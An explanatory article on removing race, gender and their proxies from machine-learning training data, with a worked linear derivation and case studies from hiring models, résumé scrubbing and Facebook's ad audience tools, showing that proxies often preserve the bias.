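# Removing race, gender and their proxies from training data: methods, results and limits

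## How a model can use race or gender without being given it

People often try to stop a machine-learning model from discriminating by removing race, gender and their stand-ins from its training data. Employers use such models to rank job applicants, banks use them to judge loans, and public bodies use them to pick out cases for investigation. The law restricts many of these decisions when they rest on a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. So when an audit finds that a model treats groups differently, its owner often deletes the attribute from the data and trains the model again. A model that does not receive the attribute as an input is called blind, and one that does is called aware. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness. It sometimes narrows the gap between groups, but it often changes very little and can also widen the gap.

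Most of these models are trained by supervised learning. A developer collects past cases and records the features of each one, such as years of education or postcode, along with a label. The label is the outcome the model should predict, such as whether the applicant got the job or whether the borrower repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers to bring the formula's outputs as close as possible to the labels. The least-squares method, for example, minimizes the sum of the squared differences between outputs and labels. Retraining repeats this procedure on changed data. It still fits the model to the old labels, so any remaining feature that helps to match them will get weight.

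Bias can enter through the label, the features or the sample. Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, imagine a company that wants to select suitable applicants. Suitability can't be observed directly, so the company uses its past hiring decisions as the label. If its interviewers marked women down, the label will reflect that. An error in the label that differs between groups is called label bias. Features can also be misleading. For example, a woman who took long leave to raise children may have fewer years of experience than an equally able man. Finally, the sample may contain so few members of one group that the model is fitted almost entirely to everyone else.

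People who clean data have six main operations to choose from:

- Deleting the attribute drops the column for race or sex and leaves the rest of the data as it was.
- Deleting proxies also drops variables, such as postcode, from which one could infer the attribute.
- Altering features keeps a variable but changes its values so that they reveal less about the group; Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, suggests trimming the length of a credit history, which would otherwise give away a borrower's age.
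- Concept erasure changes the model's internal numerical representation of a text or image so that nobody can read the attribute from it.
- Reweighting gives some records more influence than others, so that group and label become statistically independent in the training data.
- Changing the label replaces the outcome that the model predicts, or corrects past labels that someone has reason to think wrong.

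Deletion, alteration and erasure change the features but not the labels. If the labels penalize one group, a model trained on them will still learn to reproduce that penalty as far as the remaining information allows.

### Proxies, single and combined

Data usually still contains plenty of information about race or gender after those columns are removed. A proxy is a variable, or a combination of variables, from which one can wholly or partly infer a protected attribute. Some single variables reveal the attribute almost perfectly. The Adult dataset, a common test case, describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the usual task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It has a column for sex and another called "relationship". Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that virtually everyone listed as "husband" is male and virtually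 everyone listed as "wife" is female. Deleting the sex column therefore removes little information about sex if the model still receives the relationship column. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) compared several algorithms on the Adult dataset with and without gender, and both their accuracy and the disparity in their predictions stayed almost the same.

A routine check for correlated variables could easily fail to flag this column. Weerts and colleagues measured the mutual information between the column and sex at 0.271, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (interchangeable). The figure is low because it averages over all the column's values, and only two of them reveal a person's sex, while the others apply to both sexes. Sharma, a researcher at the lending company Upstart, therefore proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value or range of values, since one such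 value is enough for a flexible model to treat a subgroup differently.

Other proxies exist only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Any former pupil over a certain age must be male, because everyone that old left before the first girls arrived. Neither the school nor the age is enough to determine sex on its own, so a reviewer who checks the variables one at a time will miss the proxy.

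A model with many variables can infer race or gender even when each variable is only weakly related to it. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. The correlation was far too small to tell anyone's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such correlations, and they add up. The usual measure of how well a classifier ranks cases is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If a feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, it predicts the group with an AUC of about 0.56 on its own. A hundred independent features of that kind reach 0.92 together, and the AUC is still 0.92 after any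 one of them is deleted.

Many other variables carry the same information as a protected attribute such as race or gender, so the information survives the deletion of any one of them. This is called redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it among the ways that ignoring an attribute fails, and observes that deleting the Facebook fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" would almost surely not conceal that someone is gay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that when there are many variables, a model retrained without the attribute will be essentially equivalent to the original. They do not claim this for small sets of hand-picked variables, where the attribute may have no good substitute. Most practical cases fall between these two, and how much of the information remains varies.

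### How much of a past penalty survives deletion

For a linear model the degree has an exact answer. Suppose that past scores followed the rule

y = bX − g·s

where X is a legitimate feature such as years of education, b is the number of points each unit of it earns, and s is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The number g is a penalty that past decision-makers took off for group membership alone. (A constant and some random noise would not affect what follows.) A developer now deletes s and fits a least-squares line to y, using only X.

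The line that least squares fits to a sum is the sum of the lines it would fit to the parts. For the part bX that line is bX itself. For s it is the best linear guess of group membership that X allows; call it ŝ. The blind model therefore predicts

bX − g·ŝ

The penalty is still in the formula, with a guess at the group standing where the group used to be.

The gap depends on how much higher ŝ is, on average, in the disadvantaged group than in the other. This difference equals R², the share of the variation in s that X accounts for. Because s is always 0 or 1, the difference between the two group averages of ŝ is the covariance of ŝ and s divided by the variance of s. The error of a least-squares guess is uncorrelated with the guess, so that covariance equals the variance of ŝ, and the variance of ŝ divided by the variance of s is R² by definition. The blind model therefore keeps g × R² of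 the penalty in the gap between groups. The same holds when X is a list of variables. It also holds for a curved model fitted by least squares if ŝ is the best guess of any shape, which can only raise R².

In an invented example, scores rise by 2 points per year of education, and one group receives a 3-point penalty. The groups are equal in size. The penalized group averages 12 years of education and the other 14, with a variance of 3 within each group. Their average scores in the data therefore differ by 7 points, 4 from education and 3 from the penalty. Across everyone, education has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −0.5 with s, so each extra year lowers the guess ŝ by 0.125. The blind model's slope is therefore 2 + 3 × 0.125 = 2.375 points per year, and it predicts a gap of 4.75 points. Without the penalty the gap would be 4, so 0.75 of the 3 penalty points remain in the predictions.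 This is one quarter of the penalty, matching the R² of 0.25 with which education predicts the group. If the developer added enough proxies to raise R² to 0.9, 2.7 points would remain. With the hundred weak features described above, R² is 0.5 and half the penalty would remain.

The blind model's slope is steeper than the true one, so low education lowers scores too much in both groups. Compared with a model that keeps the true slope of 2 and spreads the average penalty evenly over everybody, the blind model scores a person with 10 years of education 1.125 points lower and a person with 16 years 1.125 points higher, whichever group they belong to. As a side effect, some members of the advantaged group score lower because of a penalty that past decision-makers never applied to them.

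Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, derived this distortion of the slope and illustrated it with fictitious salaries. Pay starts at 1,000, rises by 100 per year of education, and is 500 lower for immigrants. A line fitted without the ethnicity column starts at 602 and rises by 128 per year, and more data would not correct it. Žliobaitė concludes that deleting the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination, and recommends training with the attribute and then replacing its term with a constant. The conclusion is true if the blind model is compared with this recommended model, but false if it is compared with an aware model, which keeps using the attribute. In the invented case above, the gap is 4 points under the recommended model, 4.75 under the blind model, and the full 7 under the aware model.

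But g can also favour the disadvantaged group. In Reid and O'Callaghan's simulated hiring data, women made up about a third of the applicants and tended to have less experience than equally suitable men. The aware model partly corrected for this by giving a negative weight to being male, and women were 27% of those it selected. When the model was retrained on experience alone, women's share fell to 17% and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. The blind model could keep only the part of the correction, g, that experience could reproduce. (Their model was logistic, so the R² formula holds only roughly.) Anyone planning to delete an attribute should therefore first check which group benefits from the aware model's use of it.

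### Leakage and the outcome gap

Researchers test cleaned data for leakage and for an outcome gap. To measure leakage, they train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the cleaned data and report how well it does. To measure the outcome gap, they compare the decisions of the model trained for the actual task between groups. They may compare acceptance rates or errors, for instance through the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a good outcome whom the model correctly identifies. The choice of rate matters because groups with equal acceptance rates can have different error rates. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. It therefore hires far more unqualified people from the second group.

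The two tests do connect in the extreme case. If the cleaned data contain no information about the attribute, a model that uses only those data cannot accept the two groups at different rates. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a review of the field, describes a graded version of this result, in which the worse a decision rule is at predicting the attribute, the smaller its disparate impact can be. However, the guarantee covers only acceptance rates, not errors, and it depends on how much of the association the cleaning has removed. If a second model fails to predict the attribute from the cleaned data, it may just be too weak, and a stronger one may succeed.

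Data can reveal applicants' race without race affecting the decisions. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that decides on home loans by ZIP code, in a city with two mostly white codes and two mostly black ones. If the bank accepts applicants from one white and one black code and rejects the rest, anybody could infer race from its data, but the decisions do not depend on race. In a worse case, the bank uses a proxy for race in every decision but still accepts both groups at the same rate. Suppose that among applicants who are keen on a loan, it accepts those from the white codes and rejects those from the black ones, and that it does the reverse among applicants who are not keen. If half of each group is keen, the acceptance rates are equal.

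Real models show the same disconnection. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods of reducing bias with an untreated model on two tasks. The first was classifying tweets as happy or sad, with tweets in African American English and in Standard American English as the two groups. The second was identifying a person's profession from a short biography, with groups defined by gender. The paper measured the outcome gap as the difference in true positive rates between groups, combined over all the classes.

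On the tweets, the untreated model had a gap of 38.8 points. A method that balanced the training data and gave the model the group cut the gap to 9.9 points, with leakage at 100%. A second method, which mixed the groups together inside the model's representation, cut leakage from 87.9% to 54.2%, not far above guessing, but left a gap of 11.9 points. On the biographies, the second method had the lowest leakage, but its gap was 15.7 points, slightly worse than the untreated model's 14.9. Across methods, the correlation between low leakage and a small gap was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. Shen and colleagues add that their leakage figures are lower bounds, since a better second model might have found more.

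These correlations are based on only a few methods, and they do not mean that erasure is useless. Training the model against an adversary that tried to detect the group narrowed the gap on both tasks. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) found something similar for recommender systems in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*. Training a model to hide demographic information made its recommendations to different groups more alike, but leakage did not reliably show which models had the larger effect, so a model's decisions have to be measured directly.

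### When proxies do most harm

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes leakage harmful by deliberately damaging training data. They used seven datasets and eight dataset-attribute pairs, and kept every model blind by leaving the attribute out of its inputs. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data. In others they flipped the same proportions of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They left the test data unchanged. They measured proxy strength as the AUC of a second model that predicted the attribute from the remaining features.

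In most pairs, removing records barely changed the gap in true positive rates, even when the training data contained nobody from the disadvantaged group. The clearest exception was gender in the Adult data, where the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Flipping labels widened the gap much more, mostly where proxies were strong. The table gives the gaps that Ceccon and colleagues found, averaged over ten runs, with the strongest proxies at the top.

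| Dataset and task | Attribute | AUC of proxies | Gap, labels intact | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays: disease | Gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult: income | Marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime: violence in US communities | Ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult: income | Gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin tumours | Skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
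| German: credit risk | Age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas: reoffending | Ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables: employment | Ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The linear derivation suggests this would happen. The model can reproduce the false labels for one group without affecting the other if the features identify the group almost perfectly, but if they identify it poorly, predictions for the other group get worse too. In the Folktables data, which come from a US census survey, the true positive rate of the advantaged group also fell. The gap there is small partly because the model became worse for everybody, which most people would not call fair.

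To test the effect of deleting proxies, Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most closely tied to the attribute, retrained, and repeated this until the second model could predict the attribute no better than chance. Each removal reduced the effect of the flipped labels on the gap, again more for gender in Adult than for ethnicity in Folktables. When they deleted a single feature without flipping any labels, the gap shrank considerably on Adult, with marital status as the attribute, but barely changed on Folktables. They suggest that developers draw up a "data bias profile" before choosing a remedy, with one number each for representation, label bias and proxies. Developers can use it to rank datasets, but it doesn't yet have thresholds for how much bias is too much.

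They argue that once a fifth of the favourable labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. This conclusion deserves more caution, because in their results the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between runs for only one of the eight pairs, marital status in Adult.

In their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues flipped the labels themselves and kept a test set without the flips, so they could see how the flips affected the model. A company that suspects its past decisions were biased usually has only those decisions to test against. If it undervalued one group in those decisions, the test labels contain the same bias, and a retrained model can pass the test while still penalizing that group.

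## Amazon's résumé screener and the attempts to make résumés gender-neutral

Amazon made the best-known attempt to edit bias out of a hiring model. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, describes the project, relying mainly on anonymous sources familiar with it. They said that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for particular job functions and locations. The team trained each model to recognize some 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

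By 2015 Amazon had realized that its models did not score candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club, and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms.

The sources said the edits did not guarantee that the models wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. One of them said the models favoured applicants who described their work with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". These verbs are weak proxies for gender, and many like them remain after someone deletes the obvious ones. Dastin does not say whether the team noticed the verbs before or after the edits, and gives no figures for men's and women's scores at either point. Nobody outside Amazon has published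 a test of the edited models. Engineers found a bias and tried to remove it term by term, but the case does not show how much they removed.

According to the sources, Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project. Gender bias was only part of the reason, as the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and produced almost random results. One source said that Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, and another said that a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

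Amazon declined to comment on the tool in an early version of the Reuters story, which Arab News carried as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), and said only that it was committed to diversity and equality. In the updated version, it added that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The anonymous sources said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked. Both accounts can be true only if looking at the tool's recommendations doesn't count as using it to evaluate candidates.

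It is also unclear what the models were trained to predict. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) write in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* that the models learned from past hiring decisions, in which men had done better. Dastin mentions only patterns in submitted résumés. If the models were trained to predict past hiring decisions, the penalty on "women's" could have come from label bias. If they instead scored people by their resemblance to earlier applicants, the shortage of women among those applicants would have been enough to produce the penalty.

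### Scrubbing names and pronouns from biographies

Researchers have since tested the same remedy on text they could examine. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies covered 28 occupations, from professors (118,400) to rappers (1,406). Each opened with a sentence that named the person's occupation. The researchers cut that sentence, trained models to predict the occupation from the rest, and inferred gender from the pronouns.

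They did this with three kinds of model: one that recorded only which words a biography contained, one that averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words' meanings), and a neural network that read the words in order. They trained each model once on the full text and once on scrubbed text, from which they had deleted the person's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. The labels were occupations that people had stated, not an employer's judgement, so a biased interviewer could not have caused the gaps that followed.

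With the full text, the simplest model correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the model correctly identified. Across occupations, the rarer either gender was, the lower its true positive rate tended to be compared with the other gender's. For the simplest model, the correlation between the gap in true positive rates and the share of women in an occupation was 0.85. This is what one would expect from a model that treats gender as evidence, since the word "she" makes "surgeon" a worse guess when few surgeons are women. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the names from the test biographies and swapped the gendered words, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the model.

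Scrubbing reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly where it was, so in this case cleaning the data and retraining did help, at almost no cost. But for some occupations the gap in true positive rates stayed very large. Its correlation with the share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the simplest model, from 0.86 to 0.71 for the word vectors, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network. (These correlations measure how closely the gaps follow the gender balance of occupations, not how large the gaps are.)

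To measure how much information about gender remained, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained more models to predict gender from scrubbed biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The simplest model was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The words that helped the network most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". When the network that predicted occupation was retrained on scrubbed biographies, it gave "women" more attention weight in every occupation, partly replacing the pronouns that had been removed.

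Adding "women" to the list of deleted words would be easy, and Amazon's engineers had done something similar. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that longer lists could remove every gender cue, because too many words correlate with gender to some degree to delete them all. Some of the difference may also arise because men and women in the same occupation specialize in different things. Their experiment also shows that scrubbing the training data but not new applications can make a network more sensitive to gendered words. The network trained on scrubbed text used word vectors that already encoded the meaning of "she", and when it was given biographies containing the word, it gave "she" more attention than the network that had seen it in training.

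### Removing thousands of words from résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc tried a much longer list. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US information-technology firms, along with each applicant's gender and whether the firm had called them back. Men and women often apply for different jobs, and a model could guess gender from that alone. Parasurama and Sedoc therefore paired each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, experience within two years of his, and similar skills. This left 174,000 résumés from each gender.

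They then removed information in stages:

1. They deleted names, email addresses, LinkedIn identifiers and other links.
2. They deleted about thirty gendered words, such as "waitress", "salesman" and "sorority".
3. They deleted every hobby on a list taken from Wikipedia.
4. They trained a large language model called BigBird to predict gender from what was left.
5. They scored each word by hiding it and measuring how far BigBird's prediction moved, a method known as SHAP, and combined the scores across résumés into one ranking.
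6. They deleted the 100 most revealing words, then the top 500, and so on up to 40,000.

After each stage they measured leakage as an AUC. The simpler classifier in the table uses only weighted word counts.

| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, emails and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Gendered words as well | Word counts | 0.75 |
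| Hobbies as well | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Top 1,000 words as well | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Top 5,000 words | BigBird | 0.76 |
| Top 10,000 words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Top 20,000 words | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Top 40,000 words | BigBird | 0.54 |

The simpler classifier got more information about gender from names and links than from any other source, and removing hobbies made almost no difference. BigBird could still predict gender well from the same résumés because it also uses the context of words. This matters more now that language models process anonymized résumés. Comparing only people who had applied for the same job lowered the figures by at most 0.03. Removing a gender direction from word vectors lowered the AUC by only 0.01.

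Parasurama and Sedoc's hand-made list missed several of BigBird's most revealing words. They had deleted "fraternity" and "sorority" but left the Greek letters in the names of particular houses. Psi, chi and tau pointed to men, while gamma, omega and zeta pointed to women. The list also missed "his", "actress", "mom" and "brother", which all rank among the top twenty words for one gender or the other. "Wellesley", the name of a women's college like those that Amazon's models marked down, is in the top ten for women. However, Amazon's two verbs are not among the top twenty verbs for men here. A list that works for one employer's résumés may therefore miss much of what reveals gender in another's.

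Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict callbacks and ran it on the same shortened résumés. They could lower the AUC for gender to about 0.70 without reducing the model's accuracy. Lowering the AUC further reduced accuracy, and the model was useless by the time gender was nearly hidden.

The 0.70 probably understates the leakage, because Parasurama and Sedoc deleted words only from the test résumés and reused the BigBird classifier that had relied on those words. A classifier retrained on the shortened résumés could have learned to use the remaining words, as the occupation network did with "women". The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the screening model was judged on how well it matched recruiters' callbacks. If those recruiters preferred men, part of the loss came from the model no longer reproducing that preference. The experiment also didn't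 compare the screening scores of men and women, so it can't show whether deleting 10,000 words would have made the screening fairer.

### How assessment companies remove predictors

Companies that sell hiring assessments have used the same remedy more selectively. HiredScore, which makes software for sorting applications, says it removes hobbies and extracurricular activities if it finds that they introduce bias. This may remove a penalty attached to a particular hobby, but the résumé experiment suggests that it would do little to hide gender. HireVue, a Utah company that scores recorded video interviews, used to describe a broader procedure in which its staff removed any factors they found contributing to bias, then retrained and retested the model.

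*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined what such companies had disclosed about their methods. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) cites that work in reporting that companies commonly claim to remove predictors but often don't disclose their exact techniques. Its five authors, who all worked at HireVue, published a full procedure and a test of it.

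These companies have a legal reason to watch the gap between groups. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains that US employment law forbids both disparate treatment, such as explicitly considering race or sex in a decision, and unjustified disparate impact, which hiring specialists usually call adverse impact. As a rule of thumb, a selection procedure has an adverse impact if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of another's. Rottman and colleagues argue that they avoid disparate treatment because they use race, sex and age to build the model but not to score applicants.

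Their method, iterative predictor removal, begins with a model trained on every predictor. For each predictor, they calculate how much it adds to the gap between two groups and divide this by how much it affects the model's scores. They combine these ratios across all the pairs of groups, giving more weight to the pairs with larger gaps. Then they delete the predictors with the highest totals, retrain, and start again. For a linear model and one pair of groups, the ratio is

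w × (average in the higher-scoring group − average in the lower-scoring group) / (|w| × SD)

where w is the predictor's weight in the model and SD is its standard deviation. The size of w cancels out and only its sign remains. The ratio is meant to spare predictors that contribute a lot to the model, but in a linear model it can't do so. If two groups differ equally in their use of two words, and both words widen the gap, the ratio treats the words alike even if one is far more useful for predicting performance.

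Rottman and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps all the predictors but changes the training objective. They added a penalty to the usual goal of minimizing prediction errors. The penalty is the squared distance between each group's average score and the overall average, summed over the groups and multiplied by a number β. Setting β to zero gives the ordinary model, and raising it penalizes gaps between groups more heavily.

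Rottman and colleagues compared the methods on 32,989 people who had applied for teaching jobs at one US organization. The models used transcripts of recorded interviews, turned into 16,285 predictors, most of which recorded whether an applicant had used a particular word. They were trained to predict a rating of teaching quality, which was available only for the 13,518 applicants the organization hired. Software estimated each applicant's sex, ethnicity and age from their name and a still from the video. It was right about ethnicity 87% of the time, and the researchers expect its errors made the gaps look smaller than they were.

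The table shows their results on test data. Validity is the correlation between a model's scores and the later ratings. The gaps are differences between groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. On average, Black applicants scored lower than White applicants, and people aged 40 or over scored lower than younger people. The last column converts the racial gap into pass rates, assuming scores follow bell curves of equal width and half of the White applicants pass.

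| Model | Validity | Black–White gap | Age gap | Black pass rate / White pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | 0.509 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 removed | 0.468 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 4,000 removed | 0.418 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
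| Penalty, β = 10 | 0.488 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

Both methods nearly closed the racial gap, but removing predictors left the model less valid. To bring the gap down to 0.07, Rottman and colleagues had to delete a quarter of the predictors, and validity fell to 0.418. The penalty reached the same gap with a validity of 0.488. Removal also reversed the small gap between men and women, moving men from 0.065 standard deviations behind to 0.070 ahead.

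Whether a model passes the four-fifths rule also depends on how selective the employer is. With β = 1 and the other assumptions unchanged, the ratio falls from 0.81 when half of the White applicants pass to 0.64 when only a tenth do.

Rottman and colleagues give two reasons why the penalty involves a smaller tradeoff than removing predictors. The penalty can reduce a predictor's weight slightly or set it to zero, while removal can only do the latter, so the penalty can produce every model that removal could. More fundamentally, removal leaves the goal of training unchanged. The ratings had a Black–White gap of 0.44, so training still rewards the model for reproducing that gap with the remaining predictors, whereas the penalty takes away that reward.

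### What a smaller gap can hide

Narrowing the gap in scores increased the model's overestimate of Black teachers' ratings relative to White teachers'. The overestimate was 0.13 standard deviations in the unchanged model and 0.42 after either the removal of 4,000 predictors or the strongest penalty. Industrial psychologists call this predictive bias, and many treat it as the definition of an unfair test. That definition assumes the ratings are accurate. If the raters marked Black teachers down, the adjusted scores may be closer to the truth than the ratings. Rottman and colleagues say the right choice depends on what causes the gap in the ratings, which they can't determine from their data.

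In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove that a flexible model adjusted to shrink a gap will almost always have predictive bias, unless the unadjusted model already met the target. They also say that the adjustment may hurt some members of the lower-scoring group. Because the model isn't given an applicant's race when it produces a score, it shrinks the gap by inferring race from the other predictors and raising the scores of people who seem to belong to that group. Members who resemble the majority on paper miss out on the increase. If the majority has higher ratings on average, these may be the group's strongest candidates, and some could lose a job they would have got under the unadjusted model.

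The proof does not directly cover linear models like the one Rottman and colleagues used, but one of their examples fits this account. A predictor that had counted slightly against applicants counted in their favour under a strong penalty. Its connection with performance had not changed, but its weight rose because that narrowed the gaps.

Zhang and colleagues also report an attempt to fix the training data instead, by adding extra copies of high-performing minority candidates until the groups were equal. The trained model's gap between groups and its accuracy both fell only slightly.

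HireVue now relies mainly on the penalty, which its *AI Readiness Guide* describes as part of the design of its interview and game scores. The company has also changed the label for its interview models, which now learn to predict the scores that trained raters give each answer. It still sometimes adjusts individual predictors. According to its *2025 Explainability Statement*, if one ethnic group passes much less often than another, staff look for inputs that are strongly related to ethnicity but matter less to the model's performance, and adjust them. Every model must then pass the company's tests for adverse impact, which include the four-fifths rule and the standardized gap between group averages. Both compare whole groups, so neither would detect a strong minority candidate who lost out in the way Zhang and colleagues describe.

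## Facebook's ad audiences after gender, age and postcode were removed

Employers can also exclude people before anyone applies, by showing a job ad only to some people. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool helps advertisers choose who sees an ad. An advertiser uploads a source list of people, such as its customers or staff, and Facebook matches their email addresses and phone numbers to user accounts. An algorithm then finds other users who resemble those on the list. In the United States the smallest audience it produces is 1% of the population, or 2.3 million users. Facebook has never published all the algorithm's inputs, but its documentation mentioned demographic information and interests.

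In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook under the Fair Housing Act, a US law against housing discrimination that also covers advertising. Facebook settled a year later and agreed to build a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads. Advertisers on the portal could not target people by age, gender, cultural affinity or ZIP code, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and had to use a minimum radius when they targeted a location. Facebook also adapted its Lookalike Audiences tool for these ads. Advertisers used the new version, Special Ad Audiences, in the same way, but its algorithm did not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests or ZIP code.

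Facebook kept the original tool for all other ads. Outsiders could therefore give both versions the same source list and compare the results, which nobody could do with Amazon's résumé models.

### The same lists in both tools

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, made this comparison between October and December 2019. To test gender, they took seven lists of 10,000 people from New York's public voter records, from all women to all men. They gave each list to both tools and paid to show both resulting audiences the same ad for Google's search engine. They couldn't use a job ad because Facebook automatically recognized job ads and would not have let one run with the original tool. Facebook tells advertisers the gender and age of the people who see an ad, so the researchers could compare the audiences directly.

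With the all-women list, the audience was 96.1% women using the original tool and 91.2% using the cleaned one. With the all-men list, it was over 99% men using the original and over 95% using the cleaned one. Switching from the all-women list to the all-men list raised men's share of the audience by about 95 percentage points with the original tool and 86 with the cleaned one, so removing gender, age and postcode reduced the list's effect on the audience's gender balance by only about a tenth. For some of the lists, the difference between the tools was too small to distinguish from chance.

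The results for age were similar. With both tools, older source lists produced older audiences. The cleaned tool made the largest difference for voters aged 65 and over, lowering the average age of the audience by up to six years.

Some of the imbalance came from outside the two tools. When the original tool was given a list with equal numbers of men and women, the ad's audience was about 70% men, perhaps because other advertisers were competing harder for women or because Facebook's delivery system favoured men for this ad.

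Race was harder to measure. Facebook does not ask users for their race and does not report it to advertisers. This also means that the settlement could mainly affect race through proxies, such as ZIP code and interests. Sapiezynski and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records, in which voters state their race, and measured how far Facebook's audiences overlapped with lists of Black and white voters:

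1. They made source lists of 10,000 Black voters and 10,000 white voters, and gave each list to both tools.
2. They made two reference lists, one of 900,000 other Black voters and one of 900,000 other white voters.
3. They asked Facebook's ad planner how many people on a reference list an ad could reach in a day.
4. They asked how many people it could reach in one of the new audiences, first with the reference list included and then with it excluded.

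In one example, an ad could reach 81,000 people on the white reference list. Excluding that list from an audience cut the audience's daily reach from 397,000 to 360,000. The audience therefore included 37,000 people from the list, or about 46% of those on it whom an ad could reach.

| Source list | Tool | Share of Black reference list in audience | Share of white reference list in audience |
|---|---|---|---|
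| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Cleaned | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Cleaned | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The cleaned tool still favoured people of the same race as those on the source list. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with other random source lists, the cleaned tool was about as skewed as the original for white lists and slightly more skewed for Black ones.

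These percentages are shares of the reference lists, so they do not give the racial make-up of the audiences. Facebook searched the whole country for similar users, while the reference lists covered only Black and white non-Hispanic voters in one state. Most members of each audience were on neither list, and their race is unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore call the racial results suggestive rather than conclusive. The test also shows only who could have seen an ad, not who saw it.

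A second researcher, Zang, found much the same in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, which tested both tools on North Carolina voters in January 2020 and January 2021. The Brookings Institution's *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook* reports the results, counting only audience members who were also on a reference list that was half Black and half white. When the source list was Black, the cleaned tool's audience was 83% Black in 2020 and 76% in 2021. When the source list was white, the audience was 83% and then 81% white, compared with 73% and 71% for the original tool. When the source list contained Black voters with common African American names who lived in mostly Black ZIP codes, the cleaned tool's audience was 97% Black in 2020, although the tool did not consider ZIP codes.

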